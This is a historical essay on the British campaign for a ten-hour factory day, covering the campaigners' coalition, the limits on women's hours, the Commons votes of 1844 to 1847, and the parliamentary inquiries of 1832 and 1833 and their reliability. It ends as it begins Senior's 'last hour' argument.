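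By 1837 the campaign itself was divided. The operatives now wanted a ten-hour day for everybody, even though that would add two hours to the younger children's day. Ashley was unwilling to lengthen any child's hours, which is partly why he abandoned the Bill he had planned for that April.

### The extension to women

Men could no longer rely on the case for protecting children to shorten their own hours, but the case for protecting women might help them. In 1841 the Short Time Committees of the West Riding of Yorkshire sent a deputation to ministers, and Hutchins and Harrison could find no earlier demand from the movement for special limits on women's work. The delegates wanted a ten-hour day for everyone between thirteen and twenty-one, and asked for "the gradual withdrawal of all females from the factories". William Gladstone, then a junior minister, sympathised with proposals to cap the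 number of women in proportion to men and to ban factory work for wives whose husbands were living.

Parliament adopted neither proposal for factories. But in 1842 it barred women from working underground in mines, after an inquiry described them dragging coal trucks on all fours with a chain and girdle. Compared with that ban, a limit on hours in mills looked mild.

Sir James Graham, the Home Secretary, proposed the limit in 1844. When he introduced his Bill, he quoted Horner's reports of women who worked thirteen, fourteen or even seventeen hours a day (Hansard, *Employment of Children in Factories*). He added a practical reason in the debate on Roebuck's motion. Most mills stopped after twelve hours, when the young persons had to stop, but a few owners kept their machines running with women over eighteen, who were cheaper than men. Several large Lancashire employers had told him they wanted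 this unfair competition ended.

Adding women raised the proportion of textile mill workers whose hours the law limited from 46 per cent to 77 per cent, according to the 1839 figures that Ashley gave the House, which appear in Hansard's *Hours of Labour in Factories*. The mills then employed 419,590 people, of whom 192,887 were under eighteen and about 130,000 were adult women. Milner Gibson, a free-trade MP, objected to Ashley's demand for ten hours on the ground that if women and young persons had to stop after ten hours, the engines and the men would have to stop too.

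### Dependants, or workers whose jobs men wanted

Graham admitted that he was departing from principle. He argued that women were a borderline case under the rule for children, because the law already held that a married woman was under her husband's control and could not decide for herself. Her husband might push her to overwork for her wages. Richard Cobden, a leader of the campaign against the Corn Laws, reportedly agreed about wives. According to a later pamphlet in *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout*, he accepted a heavy penalty, for textile print works, on any husband who connived at his wife's employment.

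Critics saw that this used one legal disability to justify another. One MP told the House that it made no sense to call interference with adults wrong and then "strike off one half of that population". Mill objected in 1848 to classing women with children, and thought the remedy for a husband's power was to give wives control of their own persons and earnings. Graham's legal point also covered too few people, since only 27½ per cent of the women and girls were married in nine mills that Horner had just visited for him. For the rest, Graham had to rely on women's physical weakness and what he called their claim on men's compassion.

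The medical evidence conflicted. Roebuck said the doctors of 1833 had found that women bore factory work better than men. Ashley quoted surgeons who blamed long hours of standing for difficult births, and one with army experience who said that soldiers never stood under arms for more than five or six hours unless they faced the enemy. None of this evidence came from a careful comparison of mill women with others. Still, it gave good reason to worry about pregnant women working twelve-hour days, but less reason for the law to treat every woman as a young person for life.

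The deputation of 1841 clearly hoped the limit would protect men's jobs in some way, and Ashley complained that women were replacing men at the power looms for lower pay. He had been told that one manufacturer preferred married women with families to support because they were "attentive, docile" and had to work as hard as they could. Opponents warned that women whose work was restricted would end up in worse trades. They cited Warrington, where children shut out of the cotton mills had gone into cutting fustian, a heavy cotton cloth, and making pinheads, which ruined their eyes.

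But a cap on hours did not shut women out directly, as the quotas and the ban on wives would have, and those demands failed. Twelve hours was already the normal day, so in most mills a woman cost her employer no more after the Act than before. Owners also could not easily have replaced women with men. In the weaving shed of the largest mill in Stockport, 651 women and girls and 21 men attended the looms. A rule that sent the women home would stop the shed and send the men home too.

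### Which partners got what they wanted

Whom a law protected determined which members of the coalition it satisfied. In 1833, those who cared most about young children got more than they had asked for, while the men got nothing they wanted. In 1844, employers who already kept to twelve hours won protection from competitors who did not. Women in the worst mills gained a shorter day, but the law gave women the same status as adolescents, and they had no vote with which to contest it.

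Parliament could have set different limits on who was protected. A government Bill of 1841 would have covered both sexes up to twenty-one, and one of 1843 would have covered only young women up to that age. When Graham brought in his own Bill, the Tory MP James Stuart Wortley asked him to include young men as well, but Graham kept to women.

The men's hours therefore continued to depend on those of women and children. The men expected to share the ten-hour day that women and young persons won in 1847, until some owners staggered those workers' shifts. The Act of 1850 addressed this for women and young persons but not for children, and *The Industrial Revolution* notes that owners could then use children in relays to help the men after the women had gone home. An Act of 1853 restricted children's work to the same period of the day, so no protected person could lawfully help a man late into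 the evening.

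## How the ten-hours coalition formed and won

Lancashire cotton spinners had been petitioning for shorter hours for twelve years before the campaign's best-known leader emerged in Yorkshire. They had gained little by then. According to a history-blog article, *The Ten Hour Movement and the 1833 Factory Act* (2011), the Act of 1819 led to only two convictions, and failed strikes against wage cuts had demoralised the men. But their union had given them practice in organising, and radical newspapers supported them. John Doherty, an Irish-born spinner, led the union in Manchester and became one of the campaign's main advocates. The spinners still lacked votes, money and allies in Parliament.

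### Oastler's letter and the agreement at Fixby Hall

Richard Oastler managed an estate near Huddersfield for an absent landowner and lived in the landowner's house, Fixby Hall. He was a Tory, an Anglican and an opponent of colonial slavery. In September 1830 John Wood, who owned a worsted mill in Bradford, told him how long children worked in that trade. Oastler wrote about this to the *Leeds Mercury*, which printed his letter in October under the title "Yorkshire Slavery". He described children whose tears wetted "the very streets which receive the droppings of an Anti-Slavery Society".

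Oastler aimed his comparison of factory children to slaves at liberal manufacturers in Yorkshire. Many of them supported abolition in the colonies, and they now had to explain why they accepted a day of thirteen hours or more for a child in Bradford. The comparison was badly overstated, since a mill owner could not sell the children who worked for him. But it suited a campaign that had to answer the free-agent argument, because Oastler held that people whom liberals called free agents were in practice "wage-slaves".

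The campaigners also used the abolitionists' methods. They issued pamphlets, collected petitions and sent speakers, whom they called missionaries, through the textile districts of England and Scotland. At Easter 1832 they marched to York for a mass demonstration.

In June 1831 a group of Huddersfield working men, most of them radicals, called on Oastler at Fixby Hall. They agreed to campaign with him for shorter hours and to leave party and religion aside, even though the struggle over parliamentary reform was under way and Oastler opposed reform. That autumn he urged factory workers to "instantly establish" their own committees in every manufacturing town and village, as The Peel Web's *The Factory Question* recounts.

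### What each partner wanted and brought

Radical and Tory workers sat on the Short Time Committees alongside local tradesmen. They wanted a shorter day for adults as well as children, and they could fill a meeting hall, collect signatures and find witnesses for an inquiry. Much of the money came from Anglican clergymen, Tory squires and friendly industrialists. The Peel Web traces the committees' organisation to the Methodists, who grouped their chapels into circuits and had taught many working people to speak in public and keep accounts. In Scotland, professional men and Presbyterian ministers were prominent on the committees in Edinburgh, Aberdeen and Paisley, while workers controlled the Glasgow committee until 1837.

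Oastler wanted a Christian society in which the rich accepted duties to the poor. He told the Archbishop of York in 1836 that the factory question was "Souls against pounds, shillings and pence". He spoke and wrote forcefully, ran the central funds and put in so much of his own money that he ended up in debtors' prison. Some of his Tory allies had a more worldly reason to join him, which was that the cause was popular and embarrassed their rivals. These allies came from established merchant and manufacturing families whose local standing was threatened by newer mill owners, many of them Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England).

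The committees also needed someone to introduce a Bill in Parliament. Michael Sadler did so in March 1832, but that December he lost the election at Leeds to the Whig historian Thomas Babington Macaulay. George Bull, an Anglican clergyman active in the campaign, then suggested Lord Ashley. Ashley was a young evangelical who cared most about the children's moral and religious life, and he brought a seat in the Commons, a title and great persistence. In 1841 he turned down office because Peel would not rule out opposing the ten-hour day. Macaulay later changed his mind and voted with the ten-hours side in 1844 and 1846.

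Clergymen and doctors made the campaign more respectable. A clergyman who knew the mill families could say that exhausted children learned nothing at Sunday school, and a doctor could turn a dispute about wages into one about health. The clergy's support also mattered in the House of Lords, where many bishops came to support the Bill in 1847, according to The Peel Web.

A few mill owners gave the campaign a knowledge of the trade that none of its other supporters could. Charles Hindley told the Commons in March 1844 that everything he had in the world depended on manufacturing. In the debate that Hansard's *Hours of labour in factories adjourned* records, he said that he had no hope that owners would shorten the day by themselves, and that workmen would never be unanimous enough to refuse longer hours. John Fielden and Joseph Brotherton, the MP for Salford, took the same side.

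The two MPs for Leeds disagreed about how many other owners shared their view. William Beckett counted 78 manufacturers in the West Riding, of whom 47 favoured ten hours, 31 favoured something between ten and eleven, and none wanted twelve. William Aldam replied that almost every flax manufacturer in Leeds had signed a memorial against ten hours. He thought opinion in the town favoured eleven, but admitted that woollen mills there usually ran for eleven hours already and flax mills for eleven and a half, so an eleven-hour law would have changed little. Hansard also records that one woollen manufacturer had refused to sign because he preferred a ten-hour law, which he expected to rid him of the inspectors.

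### What the partners disagreed about

Most of the Tory founders opposed both parliamentary reform and workers' organisations, though many of the operatives wanted the vote and the Lancashire campaign had grown out of a trade union. *The Ten Hour Movement and the 1833 Factory Act* describes thousands of workers who overlooked their leaders' hostility to reform in 1831 and 1832 because the leaders were useful in the campaign for shorter hours. After 1838 many of these workers gave more of their time to Chartism.

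Trade unionism caused an open split. In November 1833 Fielden and Robert Owen launched the Society for Promoting National Regeneration to press for Fielden's eight-hour day. Oastler refused to join and stayed with a society he had founded the month before. When the Regeneration society collapsed in 1834, much of the Short Time agitation collapsed with it, according to a companion article, *Factory reform in the 1840s* (2011).

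In the same year Parliament passed a new Poor Law, which aimed to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get relief. Oastler and many of his supporters campaigned hard against it. This put Oastler at odds with his own party, because the leaders of both main parties had backed the law. It also took time and money away from the factory campaign. Ashley tried to get a ten-hour limit into Bills in 1838, 1839 and 1841, and failed each time.

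Religious division did the campaign the most damage in 1843, when Sir James Graham introduced a Factory Bill that would have put new schools for factory children largely under the control of the Church of England. Anglican clergy were among the campaign's strongest supporters, but many mill families were Dissenters. Opponents of the school clauses sent Parliament more than two million signatures. The government dropped first the clauses and then the whole Bill, which delayed protection for the children by a year.

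The coalition's members did not fully agree even on ten hours. Hindley and Brotherton would accept eleven hours as a first step. Oastler privately supported the Lancashire workers' demand that the law stop the engines, but said he dared not make the demand himself.

### The votes of 1844, 1846 and 1847

Graham tried again in 1844 with a Bill that kept the twelve-hour day, and Ashley set out to amend it. The table gives the main votes that followed, as Hansard and its companion volumes report them.

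| Date | Question | Votes for shorter hours | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March 1844 | Whether the legal night should start at six rather than eight | 179 | 170 |
| 22 March 1844 | Whether the limit should be twelve hours | 186 | 183 |
| 22 March 1844 | Whether the limit should be ten hours | 181 | 188 |
| May 1844 | Ashley's clause for eleven hours, then ten | 159 | 297 |
| May 1846 | Second reading of the Ten Hours Bill | 193 | 203 |
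| 17 February 1847 | Second reading of Fielden's Bill | 195 | 87 |
| 3 March 1847 | Whether to take the Bill into committee | 190 | 100 |
| 3 May 1847 | Third reading | 151 | 88 |

The first vote was on the definition of night. Protected persons could not work at night, so starting the night earlier shortened their working day. If night ran from six in the evening to six in the morning, about ten and a half hours remained for work after meals. Graham called this a virtual ten hours Bill. *Factory reform in the 1840s* counts 95 Conservatives who voted with Ashley against their own government.

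Four days later the House rejected a twelve-hour limit and then, the same night, a ten-hour limit. Both failed because five members voted against both. One of them, Aldam, had just told the House that Leeds preferred eleven hours.

Graham withdrew the Bill and brought in another. The Spectator's *Postscript* reported that in May Ashley proposed a gentler clause, with a limit of eleven hours from that October and ten from October 1847. Peel answered that the House should not give way merely because the people wanted the change, and that he would leave office if he lost. Lord John Russell, who led the Whig opposition, protested that members who agreed with Ashley would now vote against him to keep the ministry in. But the figures in Hansard suggest that Peel's threat worked mainly by bringing in members who had stayed away before. Compared with the March vote on ten hours, Ashley's side fell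 by only 22, while the other side grew by 109.

Ashley introduced a new Bill in January 1846 but soon gave up his seat, because he represented an agricultural county and could no longer defend the Corn Laws. Fielden took over the Bill and lost its second reading by ten votes. By then the Conservatives had split between Protectionists, who defended the Corn Laws, and Peelites, who followed the prime minister in repealing them. The London *Standard* sorted the members, including the tellers who counted the votes, into three groups.

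| Group in 1846 | For the Bill | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Protectionists | 117 | 51 |
| Peelites | 7 | 73 |
| Whigs | 71 | 81 |

The *Standard* also counted 46 members who had supported ten hours in 1844 but did not vote in 1846. A quarter of them could have reversed the result.

Peel lost office that summer. Russell became prime minister with a Cabinet that could not agree on factory hours, so the government took no side. Fielden brought back much the same Bill in January 1847 and won its second reading by more than a hundred votes. The House then chose ten hours over eleven by 144 to 66. According to Hansard, Henry Labouchere, a minister who opposed the Bill, said at the third reading that some members had preferred ten because they thought the experiment would fail sooner. The Lords passed the Bill, and it became law on 8 June.

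### Did landowners take revenge for the Corn Laws?

A Whig MP alleged in 1847 that landlords were punishing the mill owners for the agitation that had helped to end the Corn Laws. This is plausible, since Lord George Bentinck, who led the Protectionists in the Commons, voted for twelve hours in 1844 but for the Ten Hours Bill in 1846 and 1847.

Votes for the ten-hours Bill rose only from 193 in 1846 to 195 in February 1847. They should have risen more if many landowners had followed him. The 1846 vote is not a perfect baseline, because the Commons had passed Corn Law repeal a week earlier and some members may already have been voting in anger. But 186 members had voted against the twelve-hour limit in March 1844, when Peel was still defending the Corn Laws.

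A comparison of the voting lists in Hansard supports the same conclusion. Of the 195 MPs who voted for the Bill in February 1847, about 128 had voted for it the year before, seven had voted against it, and the rest had not voted. Only about a dozen of the 195 had supported twelve hours on 22 March 1844. Benjamin Disraeli, who attacked Peel as fiercely as anyone over the Corn Laws, had already voted for shorter hours in 1844.

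Some landowners may have supported a ten-hours limit out of resentment even before the Corn Laws were repealed. *Factory reform in the 1840s* argues that by 1844 the Anti-Corn Law League had annoyed them enough to make Ashley's amendment an easy form of revenge. Division lists cannot rule this out because they record votes, not motives, but they do show that repeal brought the Bill few new supporters.

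Repeal had a far greater effect on the Bill's opponents. Of the 203 members listed against the Bill in Hansard in 1846, about 70 opposed it again in February 1847. Seven changed sides and the remaining 125 or so did not vote, a few because they had left the House. The change was sharpest among the Protectionists. Of the 51 whom the *Standard* had counted against the Bill, only four voted against the second reading in 1847. They had followed Peel in 1846, but they owed him no loyalty after the party split, and warnings that the Bill would ruin northern manufacturers no longer troubled them much.

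John Leader, an opponent of the Bill, complained in Hansard that the February vote was unfair because it took place on a Wednesday, a day for railway Bills and other private business. But the third reading was on a Monday, and the opposition still got only 88 votes.

Repeal of the Corn Laws also weakened the opponents' case. For years free traders had said that cheap bread would help workers more than shorter hours. In a debate that March, recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons*, Russell recalled that great manufacturers in the League had told him ten hours' work a day would be enough once the laws had gone. He did not accuse them of bad faith, but other members thought Parliament should hold them to what they had said.

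### Did the trade depression do it?

By early 1847 many cotton mills were working short time. Fielden told the House that the mills of John Bright, the Bill's most prominent opponent, were at a standstill. Another supporter claimed that adult factory workers had averaged less than ten hours a day since 1837. He offered no calculation, but his claim made it harder to argue that the trade could not survive on ten hours. An owner with idle machines also had less to lose immediately from a law that stopped them early.

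Earlier hard times had not been enough to produce a ten-hour law, however. In 1844 Peel said that trade was only just recovering from "four disastrous years", and Ashley's victory in committee came during that recovery.

The mill owners also kept resisting in 1847. Their association in Manchester collected the names of 323 firms for a protest against the Bill. Fielden said that some of the firms had never agreed to sign, while Bright blamed a printer for misreading names. Whatever the true number, these owners plainly still expected the law to cost them something. The slump seems more likely to have helped in Parliament, where it gave doubtful members a reason to stay away.

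### What the campaign contributed

Support stayed close to 190 votes from 1844 to 1847. This does not show that campaigning made little difference, because somebody had to build such a large block of votes for a measure that both party leaders had opposed in 1843. The case of George Muntz, an MP for Birmingham, helps to explain how the block grew. He told the House in 1844 that he did not think Ashley's amendment sound in general principle, but that he would vote for it, partly because every operative he had met in the cotton districts hoped for its success.

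The campaign failed in 1846 after opponents argued that workers would be content with eleven hours and would not accept lower wages. The committees responded over the following winter by holding 21 meetings in the textile towns. Each meeting voted for ten hours rather than eleven, even if wages fell in proportion.

This had some effect on the prime minister, Russell. Hansard's *House Of Commons* records that in April 1847 he told the House he thought eleven hours safer and regretted the choice of ten. But he said that if the Bill threatened workers' wages so badly, he would have expected many of them to petition against it, and he had heard of no such petition. He voted for the Bill.

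Campaigning therefore explains why there was a Bill, and nearly 200 members ready to vote for it, when the opposition weakened in 1847. The opposition weakened for other reasons, mainly the Corn Law split, which removed a prime minister who was prepared to resign over the question and freed much of his party from following him. The depression probably helped too, but less.

### The compromise of 1850

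The coalition's partners had put up with deep differences over the vote, unions and the Church because they needed to agree only on a ten-hour limit to the working day. In 1850 the government asked them to accept a change to that limit.

Early that year a court ruled that owners could employ women and young persons in relays. The government offered to end the practice by confining these workers' hours to a fixed span, usually 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and ending their work at 2 p.m. on Saturdays. In exchange, the working week would rise from 58 hours to 60.

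Ashley accepted. He had returned to the Commons in 1847 as MP for Bath, defeating John Arthur Roebuck. He wanted peace with the employers, and Throndson, in *A Question of Principle or Degree*, quotes his hope for "the restoration of harmony and good feeling". Ashley told the House that only a small minority of manufacturers had used shifts, and he praised the many who had properly carried out the Act of 1847.

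The bargain also fit what he had always wanted from the law. It let a girl finish at six and go home or to an evening class, which she could not do when her ten hours were scattered between half past five in the morning and half past eight at night. The new working day was almost the one his amendment of March 1844 would have created.

Oastler refused to give up the ten-hour day, and many workers in the textile towns felt that Ashley had betrayed them. They had a strong case. Their meetings had explicitly rejected an eleven-hour day, they had offered to accept lower wages in return for ten, and Parliament had granted it. Now they would have to work an extra half hour on five days of the week because some employers had found a way round the Act. Fielden, who might have spoken for them in the Commons, had died in 1849.

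The compromise also left out the provision that mattered most to the men, a requirement that children too stop work at six. Hansard's *Factories bill* records that Ashley moved to add the words "no child" to the clause, but the House refused. Parliament did not impose this requirement until 1853, and it did not restore the ten-hour day until 1874.

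## How parliamentary inquiries shaped the debate

By the time Parliament passed the ten-hour law in 1847, its members had been hearing evidence about factory children for more than thirty years. Some members wanted to learn what went on in the mills. Others had already made up their minds and wanted an inquiry because its printed evidence could win public support for a Bill, because hearing witnesses could delay one, or because the people running it might propose a different remedy. The inquiries of 1832 and 1833 served all these purposes, and historians were still arguing about them a century later.

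### Sadler's committee

Hutchins and Harrison report that the manufacturers pressed for a select committee on Michael Sadler's Ten Hours Bill. Lord Morpeth, who supported the Bill, said in an April 1833 debate that Sadler had accepted the committee only because he could not prevent it (Hansard, *Factories Commission*).

As chairman, Sadler arranged to call his own witnesses first and have the mill owners reply afterwards. He heard 89 witnesses between April and August 1832. Samuel Kydd, whose *The History of the Factory Movement* (1857) presents the campaigners' side, counted 11,618 questions to these witnesses. The session ended before the owners' turn came, and the evidence went to the printer without their reply. One committee member, Horatio Ross, complained that he had left London believing there would be no report.

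Abraham Whitehead, a clothier from near Holmfirth in Yorkshire, was a typical witness. He had visited the local woollen mills almost every week for twenty years. In summer he had seen small children going to work at five or six in the morning and still working between nine and ten at night. They ate their breakfast porridge from a pot at the end of the machine, a few spoonfuls at a time. He also told the committee a story he had heard from the mother of a neighbour's child. The child had come home at eleven one night, and the mother, who had no clock, woke the child for work again at about two. This secondhand story is weaker evidence than what Whitehead saw himself.

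Newspapers filled their columns with such evidence in January 1833. The Spectator hoped these were the worst cases, but thought the need for a law was evident "to the minds of all but the most brutal". Campaigners printed a placard that gave the views of 21 medical men on how long a child could safely work. One of them, James Blundell of Guy's Hospital, called factory towns "nurseries for feeble bodies and fretful minds". An address issued with the placard urged readers to ask parliamentary candidates whether they would support the Bill.

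The evidence also helped recruit Sadler's successor, Lord Ashley. Hutchins and Harrison say that reading extracts from it had stirred his sympathies before the Short Time Committees approached him. Ashley had no mill or wages at stake, so an appeal to his own interests could hardly have persuaded him.

Some witnesses lost their jobs for answering the committee's summons. In July 1832 Sadler presented petitions from two of them, Charles Stewart and Alexander Deans. He told the Commons of another witness who was dismissed even though he had praised his employer as one of the kindest masters in the business. Kydd says that Sadler then stopped calling factory workers and ended the hearings with the doctors' evidence.

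### Why the mill owners wanted another inquiry

In April 1833 John Wilson Patten, a Lancashire MP, asked the House of Commons for a royal commission. Manufacturers wanted to clear their names, and he gave figures to show how one-sided the first inquiry had been. Fifty-one witnesses had come from Leeds and its neighbourhood, and none from the west of England. Fifteen of the 21 medical witnesses lived in London and had little or no experience of factories.

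Patten also believed that mills could employ children in relays as another remedy. He did not oppose limiting children's hours, and told the House that "to that they were all agreed". Two years earlier, Parliament had refused to extend even a twelve-hour limit to the woollen mills. Sadler's evidence was one-sided, but it had helped move the argument from whether to legislate to how to do it.

Ashley's supporters suspected that the commission was really meant to delay the Bill. The committee of 1832 had already delayed it by one session. Matthias Attwood pointed out that the owners had not asked for a commission while Sadler was taking evidence, and had complained of injury to their reputations only when the Bill came back. John Fielden predicted that other owners would tidy up their mills before the commissioners arrived.

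Ashley could point to an earlier example of this. In 1818 a committee of manufacturers had sent doctors round the mills. One said he had examined 1,170 people in nine hours, less than half a minute each. Several workers with deformities later testified that they had been sent out of the way before the doctors came.

In the debate, Thomas Gisborne, who wanted the commission, said nobody could believe that children in Wales had worked for twenty-four hours on end. Charles Wynn then read out statements from a coroner's inquest in Montgomeryshire on Jane Jones, an eight-year-old who had burned to death after her clothes caught fire in a mill. Several manufacturers had told the coroner that thirty-six hours' continuous work was impossible, but one of them, George Green, said he had occasionally known children to work for twenty-four, always by their own choice. The girl's father said she had usually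 worked twelve or thirteen hours a day, including meals. Wynn thought the owners deserved a hearing, but he also thought the House already had ample grounds for a law without any of Sadler's evidence.

The House approved the commission by 74 votes to 73. Patten had reworded his motion to reassure the doubters, asking for a report in time to legislate that session. Ashley said after the vote that some factory Bill would now clearly have to pass.

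### The boycott

The government chose the commissioners, who took evidence in private. Campaigners expected them to side with the mill owners and accept their hospitality. The Manchester operatives asked the King to recall the commission, and when that failed the Short Time Committees refused to give evidence.

A meeting in Leeds resolved to have no communication with a tribunal "adverse to the Ten Hours Bill in origin, adverse in spirit". A meeting in Huddersfield objected to an "inquisitorial itinerant" who would ask whether their children should work more than ten hours. It petitioned the Commons to refuse the commissioners their pay and to impeach whoever had authorised the inquiry. One sheet printed that year had a mocking title that begins *The Commissioners came in last night under the cover of darkness*, continues "which they love" and gives the place where they were staying.

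There was also a practical case for the boycott, since workers had lost their jobs for testifying in 1832 and Ashley had warned that the commissioners would have no power to make an unwilling witness answer. But private hearings might have suited frightened workers better than a committee that printed their evidence. The Short Time Committees seem to have objected mainly to the inquiry itself, because they thought the facts were already known.

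### What the commissioners found

Three men ran the commission from London: the economist Thomas Tooke, the doctor Thomas Southwood Smith, and Edwin Chadwick, a follower of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Twelve others left at the end of April to travel through the manufacturing districts. On the morning of 10 June, one of them, in Greenock, received an order to send off his report that night.

| | Sadler's committee, 1832 | Factories Inquiry Commission, 1833 |
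|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | MPs, with Sadler in the chair | Government appointees |
| Who chose the witnesses | Sadler, with help from the ten-hours campaigners | The commissioners, from those willing to come |
| Who testified | Mainly workers and doctors; the owners never had their turn | Owners, workers and doctors, but not the Short Time Committees |
| Oath | No | Yes, though some witnesses declined it |
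| Main questions | What long hours did to children | The same, and also whether relays would work and why people wanted the Bill |
| Main results | Accounts of exhaustion, beatings and deformity | Excessive hours did harm health and schooling, but owners rarely ordered cruelty |
| What followed | No Act; Ashley took up the Ten Hours Bill | The Act of 1833 |

To general surprise, the commissioners' first report supported legislation. They agreed with Sadler's witnesses on the central point, that long hours harmed children's health and schooling, and said the resulting disease was often incurable. UK Parliament's text of the 1833 Act opens with the same grounds, that the hours were too long for the children's "Health and Means of Education".

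They disagreed about cruelty. They accepted that adults beat children in the mills, but found that beatings had become less common and that most owners forbade them. The workmen who hired the children did most of the beating.

The commissioners also caught at least one witness exaggerating. Joseph Hebergam had told Sadler's committee that he often had accidents at work. He later told the commission that he had meant "hurting my knuckles" on the machinery and could remember nothing worse (Harbor, *Why was legislation to improve factory conditions enacted between 1833 and 1850*).

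The commission was also criticised. The Spectator had called for a law in January, but in July it attacked "cheap-humanity-men" and complained that the London board had left the medical evidence out of its first report and had drawn conclusions that its travelling colleagues did not support. It thought the board had overstated the harm, because those colleagues had found that factory work damaged children in badly run mills but not in good ones.

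### How far to trust Sadler's witnesses

In *The Factory System of the Early Nineteenth Century* (1926), reprinted by Mises Daily, the economist William Hutt argued that Sadler had picked extreme cases and presented old abuses as current ones. None of Sadler's witnesses had testified on oath. Only three came from Manchester, and the commission could persuade only one of them to repeat his evidence. He would not swear to it, and the commissioners found it "absolutely false". Hutt added that even Friedrich Engels, who opposed the mill owners, had called Sadler's report "emphatically partisan".

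Much of this criticism is fair. Richard Oastler told a London meeting in 1833 that the campaigners had selected their workers "with the greatest care", though he said they had left many at home for fear they would be dismissed. Sadler also asked leading questions. When he asked Matthew Crabtree, who had worked in a mill as a child, whether the beating went on perpetually towards the end of the day, Crabtree answered, "Perpetually." The Victorian Web suggests, more charitably, that Sadler knew what his witnesses had to say and was helping them say it.

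Other parts of Hutt's case are weaker. A witness who would not repeat his evidence in 1833 may have been lying in 1832, but he may also have been keeping to the boycott or protecting his job. Hutchins and Harrison also say the owners' interests were well represented on Sadler's committee, and Oastler recalled that members had cross-examined him.

The large number of Leeds witnesses is also easier to defend than Patten allowed. Lord Molyneux, who seconded Patten's motion, complained that the committee had heard from workers in wool, flax and silk but had learned nothing about the present state of the cotton districts. But cotton was the only branch where the law already limited children's hours, so the committee had good reason to start elsewhere if it wanted to find where children most needed a new law. Still, readers who took Yorkshire woollen mills as a guide to Lancashire cotton mills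 would have been badly misled.

The medical evidence had faults on both sides. Gisborne counted 131 lines of questions to one surgeon and only 71 lines of answers. Hutt found that six of the nine doctors who spoke to the elder Peel's committee in 1816 knew factories only by hearsay. The owners' doctors of 1818 had been inside the mills, but one of them, Edward Hulme, said that without evidence of injury he could not name any number of hours that would harm a child. Hutt admired his caution, but it was little help to a Parliament that had to set a limit on hours.

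Hutt thought the commission had answered nearly all the charges made before Sadler's committee. He mentions in a footnote that Wing argued in 1837 that the commission had abundantly confirmed them. Both men could find support in its findings, because the commissioners cleared most owners of cruelty but confirmed that the hours were harmful. One commissioner, Cowell, measured and weighed factory children and found them as tall as other children and only slightly lighter. This counts against the claim that mills commonly stunted growth, though children who had become too ill to work would not have been measured.

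Hutt conceded that carefully chosen passages from these inquiries could support almost any claim. Sadler's witnesses are good evidence that some mills worked small children for fifteen hours or more, but not of how many mills did so. The case for a limit did not depend on that number, because the commissioners thought the ordinary working day was harmful enough to justify one.

### What the boycott cost

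The Short Time Committees stayed away from the inquiry, so other people, such as the sceptical E. C. Tufnell, described their motives. The commissioners heard a great deal from employers, some of whom suggested the salaried inspectors that the Act created. The commissioners also proposed having children work in relays, which the campaigners hated.

It is less clear that taking part would have stopped the relays. Several large employers who gave evidence also opposed them, including Strutt of Derbyshire and McConnel of Lancashire. So did a Scottish manager named Buchanan, who warned that a mill could not collect and train a second set of hands for years. The Spectator found his answers in a separate printing, because the board had not published the employers' written replies with its first report. Hutt notes that more than five hundred employers' statements appeared in 1834, after the Act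 had passed. If the London board could disregard the owners on this point, it could probably have disregarded the spinners too.

The boycott's damage to the record is more certain. Most of the workers' testimony in favour of ten hours was still the unsworn evidence of 1832, which opponents could keep calling untested. The men had expected the campaign to win without the commission's help. They held a huge protest near Bradford on 1 July 1833, but Parliament passed the government's Bill in August.

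### From the mines to the potteries

Ashley had opposed the commission of 1833, but in 1840 he asked for a new one to examine work that the Factory Acts did not cover. Tooke and Southwood Smith, who had served on the 1833 commission, joined the new Children's Employment Commission with two factory inspectors, Leonard Horner and Robert Saunders.

The Children's Employment Commission published its first report, on mines, in May 1842. Assistant commissioners had gone down the pits and taken statements from the children. Sarah Gooder, aged eight, opened and shut a ventilation door in a Yorkshire colliery. "I have to trap without a light and I'm scared," she told them.

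The report also had pictures, which was unusual for an official paper. In one, a boy and a girl, barely clothed, cling together astride an iron bar while a woman winds them up the shaft. Members of Parliament who would never read hundreds of pages of testimony could take in the pictures at a glance, and newspapers could copy them. Lord Londonderry, a major coal owner, complained about the pictures in the House of Lords.

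By August, Parliament had banned women, girls, and boys under ten from working underground. The miners had no equivalent of the Short Time Committees, and many landowners in both Houses drew income from coal. Nobody with much power stood to gain from the law, so the evidence probably mattered more here than it did in the mills. But it did not entirely overcome the owners' interests. Many coalfields had already stopped sending women underground, so owners there lost nothing from banning them. Boys were still useful in most pits, and Ashley had to accept a minimum age of ten for them instead of the thirteen he had asked for.

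The same commission published a second report in 1843, on children in other trades, including pottery, lace and metalwork. Parliament soon regulated only one of these trades, textile printing, in 1845. The commissioners had used the same methods and found children as young as those in the mines, but there were no comparable pictures, and no strong campaign took up the findings.

Ashley, by then Earl of Shaftesbury, called for a fresh inquiry in 1861. The new commissioners, who included Tufnell, began work in 1862 and reported on one group of trades after another. In the Staffordshire potteries they met William Wood, aged nine, who had started work before he was eight. He carried moulded ware to the drying room from six in the morning until about nine at night. In the match factories they heard that phosphorus rotted the workers' jaws.

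This time some employers wanted a law. Twenty-six pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, told the government that competition prevented them from agreeing among themselves to shorten the children's hours. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries and match works in 1864, and the commission's later reports led to the two Acts of 1867. The commissioners of 1843 had already described children doing William Wood's job in the same district.

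## What shorter hours were predicted to do and what they did

The inquiries gave Parliament plenty of testimony about exhausted children, but little reliable information about what a shorter day would cost. Only the mill owners had the accounts, and many of them predicted ruin. William Harter, whose evidence Macmillan reprints in a history textbook, said a ten-hour law would force him either to spend another £3,000 or £4,000 on buildings and machinery or to give up a sixth of his business. He assumed that a mill running a sixth less time would produce a sixth less.

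### Senior's last hour

In March 1837 Nassau Senior toured the cotton districts, talked mostly to mill owners, and wrote to the President of the Board of Trade about what he learned. The law then let most mills run for twelve hours on five days and nine on Saturday, an average of eleven and a half hours a day. Senior argued in *Letters on the Factory Act* that the whole net profit of such a mill came from the last hour of the day.

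Senior imagined an owner who put £80,000 into a mill and its machinery and £20,000 into raw material and wages, and whose goods sold for £115,000 a year. He divided the working day into 23 half-hours, each of which produced £5,000 of the year's output. The first 20 half-hours produced £100,000, which replaced the owner's capital. The next produced £5,000, which made up for the wear and ageing of the mill and machinery. The last two produced £10,000, a net profit of 10 per cent. Senior concluded that closing an hour earlier would destroy the net profit, and that closing an hour and a half earlier would also leave nothing to make up for the wear and ageing.

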